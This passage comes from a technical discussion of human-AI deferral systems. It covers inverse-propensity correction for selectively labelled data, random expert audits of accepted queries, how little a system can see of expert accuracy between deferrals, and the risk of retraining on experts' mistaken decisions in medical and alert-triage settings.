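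The standard correction weights each labelled example by one divided by its chance of getting a label. This fails if some queries have no chance of being labelled, so the system should also send experts a small random sample of the queries it accepts. This sample measures the classifier's error rate on accepted queries well but finds lookalikes slowly. With five missed OOD items among 9,608 accepted ones, an expert would have to check about 1,900 on average to find one.

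Information about the experts is selective in the same way. Mou and colleagues point out that a system can observe whether an expert was right only if it deferred the query and somebody later verified the answer. Between deferrals, their method keeps using the last observed result. If a system stops deferring to a radiologist because she did badly in the morning, it gets no evidence of whether she improves in the afternoon.

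Experts' mistakes can become training labels. If a hospital retrained its model on the treatment decisions from the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the model would learn that many patients who needed treatment did not. Ghantasala and colleagues likewise warn that when analysts wrongly dismiss alerts, the classifier learns to dismiss similar ones. Where possible, labels should come from a later and more reliable source, such as the biopsies and 39 months of follow-up in the British mammography data.
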